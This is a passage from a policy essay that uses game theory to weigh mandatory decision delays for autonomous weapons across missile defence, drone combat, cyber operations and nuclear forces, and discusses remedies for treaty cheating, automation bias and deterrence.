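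Small battles would be easier to test. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in fights between company-sized American and Russian units. If researchers made one side in such a game pause before each shot, they could estimate how much a side loses by waiting when its opponent doesn't.

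### Missile defence, drones, cyber operations and nuclear forces

The cost of waiting alone varies so much that one minimum for all uses of force would make little sense.

| Use of force | What a state could lose by waiting alone | Where a wait could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | The ship or base under attack | Nowhere between detection and interception |
| Short-range drone combat | Many of its drones | Before sending them, or in peacetime encounters |
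| Cyber operations | Data, or access to an enemy network | Before retaliating, but not before blocking an attack |
| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack | Some weapons, but not the ability to retaliate | Before any retaliation |

Missile defence does not hurt a rival that has not fired, so a state usually gains no unfair lead by firing interceptors quickly. The main danger is a mistake like the one in 2003, when a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British aircraft as a missile.

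Suppose two groups of 20 armed drones meet, and each drone has an even chance of destroying one opponent. If one group fires first, it destroys ten. The ten survivors fire back and destroy five, so the faster side ends the exchange with 15 drones and the slower side with ten. The next exchange would widen the gap, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Waiting would be less risky for a lone patrol drone, because its owner would lose only one machine.

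A wait would also help only if operators could learn something during it. Breaking Defense (2024) described an exercise set in a future South China Sea crisis, in which the United States and China both deployed large uncrewed forces. It noted that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the connection works. If the screen shows only a blurred shape, two more minutes of looking may not show what it is.

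**Cyber operations.** Software has to block some attacks immediately. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation uses automatic defences against cyber and electronic attacks as its example of systems that must work at machine speed. A state could let its software disconnect a computer at once but require a wait before the software attacked a network in another country. Working out who was responsible often takes longer than ten minutes anyway. Waiting is riskier for a planned cyberattack, because the target might close the security hole in the meantime.

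Horowitz argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons have less need to take risks with automation. He thinks this may explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core parts of the nuclear system. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose nuclear forces are more vulnerable, might find automation more tempting.

Better surveillance could weaken that confidence, but Horowitz doubts that AI alone will expose submarines and mobile launchers. Locating a launcher is not enough, because it can drive away while the attacker relays its position and the weapon is in flight. Small underwater drones have limited power, and communicating underwater is difficult. He acknowledges that faster progress in AI, batteries and communications could change this.

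Conventional strikes can also threaten nuclear forces. Laird imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons around 2030 to destroy air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic. Even if NATO saw this as a normal way to push back an invasion, Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same networks. Waiting before striking such targets could be more valuable than waiting before striking an ordinary depot, because a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

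### Remedies for cheating

Exempting fire against incoming missiles is the easiest remedy, because it gives a government less reason to break the rule. But even this narrow exemption could favour a state with much better defences. Laird notes that Moscow sees American missile defences as supporting a wider ability to attack Russian forces, since the defences could stop some of Russia's retaliation.

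Matching suspension would let the victim of a breach ignore the minimum decision time for the same kind of strike, for as long as the breach lasted. Both sides would then return to the rule. This would deter cheating less than ending the agreement for good. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, d<sup>k</sup> would have to be at least 1/2 instead of 1/3, so d would have to be at least 0.50 if the breach were discovered after one round and 0.87 if it were discovered after five.

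A temporary response does less damage than a permanent one if the accusation is wrong. If each round brought a 2 per cent chance of a false accusation, an agreement that ended at the first one would last only 50 rounds on average, whereas one with matching suspension could recover. A state that wanted to attack might invent a breach as an excuse, so the agreement should require states to present evidence before suspending the rule, though this would do little to protect anyone once a war had begun.

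Physical delay gives a rival warning but does not guarantee that the rival can catch up. Suppose each side needs 25 hours to replace the chips that enforce a wait in its drones. If one side starts secretly and the other finds out five hours later, the cheater will finish five hours earlier, just as it would if the job took one hour.

A 25-hour job gives the victim 20 hours' warning before any of the cheater's drones can strike without waiting. In that time, it could move aircraft to other bases, send ships to sea and call the rival government. With a one-hour job, the victim would discover the breach four hours after drones could first strike without waiting. Physical delay is therefore most useful to a state whose forces can protect themselves when warned.

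Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the need for warning, because an attacker would gain less from striking first and its victim would lose less. If this raised the stag hunt payoff for waiting while the rival acts from 0 to 0.5, a state would need to be only 33 per cent sure that its rival would wait to justify waiting itself, down from 50 per cent. If that payoff rose above 1, the state should wait whatever it expected its rival to do.

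Building such forces can conflict with other kinds of arms control. Schelling (1980) noted in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual view of missile limits. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If both sides have 1,000 missiles, about 500 would survive. If a treaty cut both sides to 100, about 50 would survive, and each government would have more reason to launch early.

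Survivable forces, such as submarines, are the strongest of these remedies because they still work if the rival cheats. They are also the slowest and most expensive to build, so a country cannot add them during a crisis.

### The case for waiting alone

A state can benefit from waiting even without a treaty, because many of its mistakes harm the state itself. In the games, acting fast lowers a state's payoff by 2 through mistakes, whether or not its rival is also fast. If the state loses less than that by being slower than its rival, it does better to wait alone than to act fast too.

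Suppose an air force plans to strike 100 buildings, ten of them by mistake. If a one-hour check caught four of the mistakes and let one real target escape, it would save four weapons and perhaps many lives. But if the targets were mobile launchers and 30 drove away during the hour, the air force would have good reason to refuse to wait.

Some of the evidence on automation bias supports waiting, as long as people use the time to check. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

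The strongest objection to minimum decision times is that a rival may not wait. In a 2016 speech quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". But bad decisions hurt the competitor as well. Matching its speed makes sense only if deciding more slowly would do more harm than the mistakes.

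The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, shows how rushing can hurt the side that rushes. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 Americans in April 2000. Although this haste was in testing a weapon rather than in deciding to fire one, it harmed the United States without any action by an enemy.

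A state that waits alone could still weaken its deterrence. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could, but would not necessarily, make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success. It recommends that the United States improve its own chances of winning. A wait meant to prevent an attack could encourage one if it made American forces look easy to defeat.

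A government should therefore announce that it will wait only in some cases. An announcement helps in a stag hunt, because a rival that expects the government to wait has less reason to act fast, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival could use it to time an attack. Washington could safely announce that it would check every AI-generated report before boarding a foreign ship, but it would be unwise to publish how long a destroyer's crew would hesitate in a missile battle.

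In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay he wrote in 1960, Schelling argued that measures against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy and that working with an enemy could even improve it. But in the near-interception of the Chinese cargo ship in 2026, the United States could have waited without China's cooperation, because its forces could have followed the ship while analysts rechecked the report.
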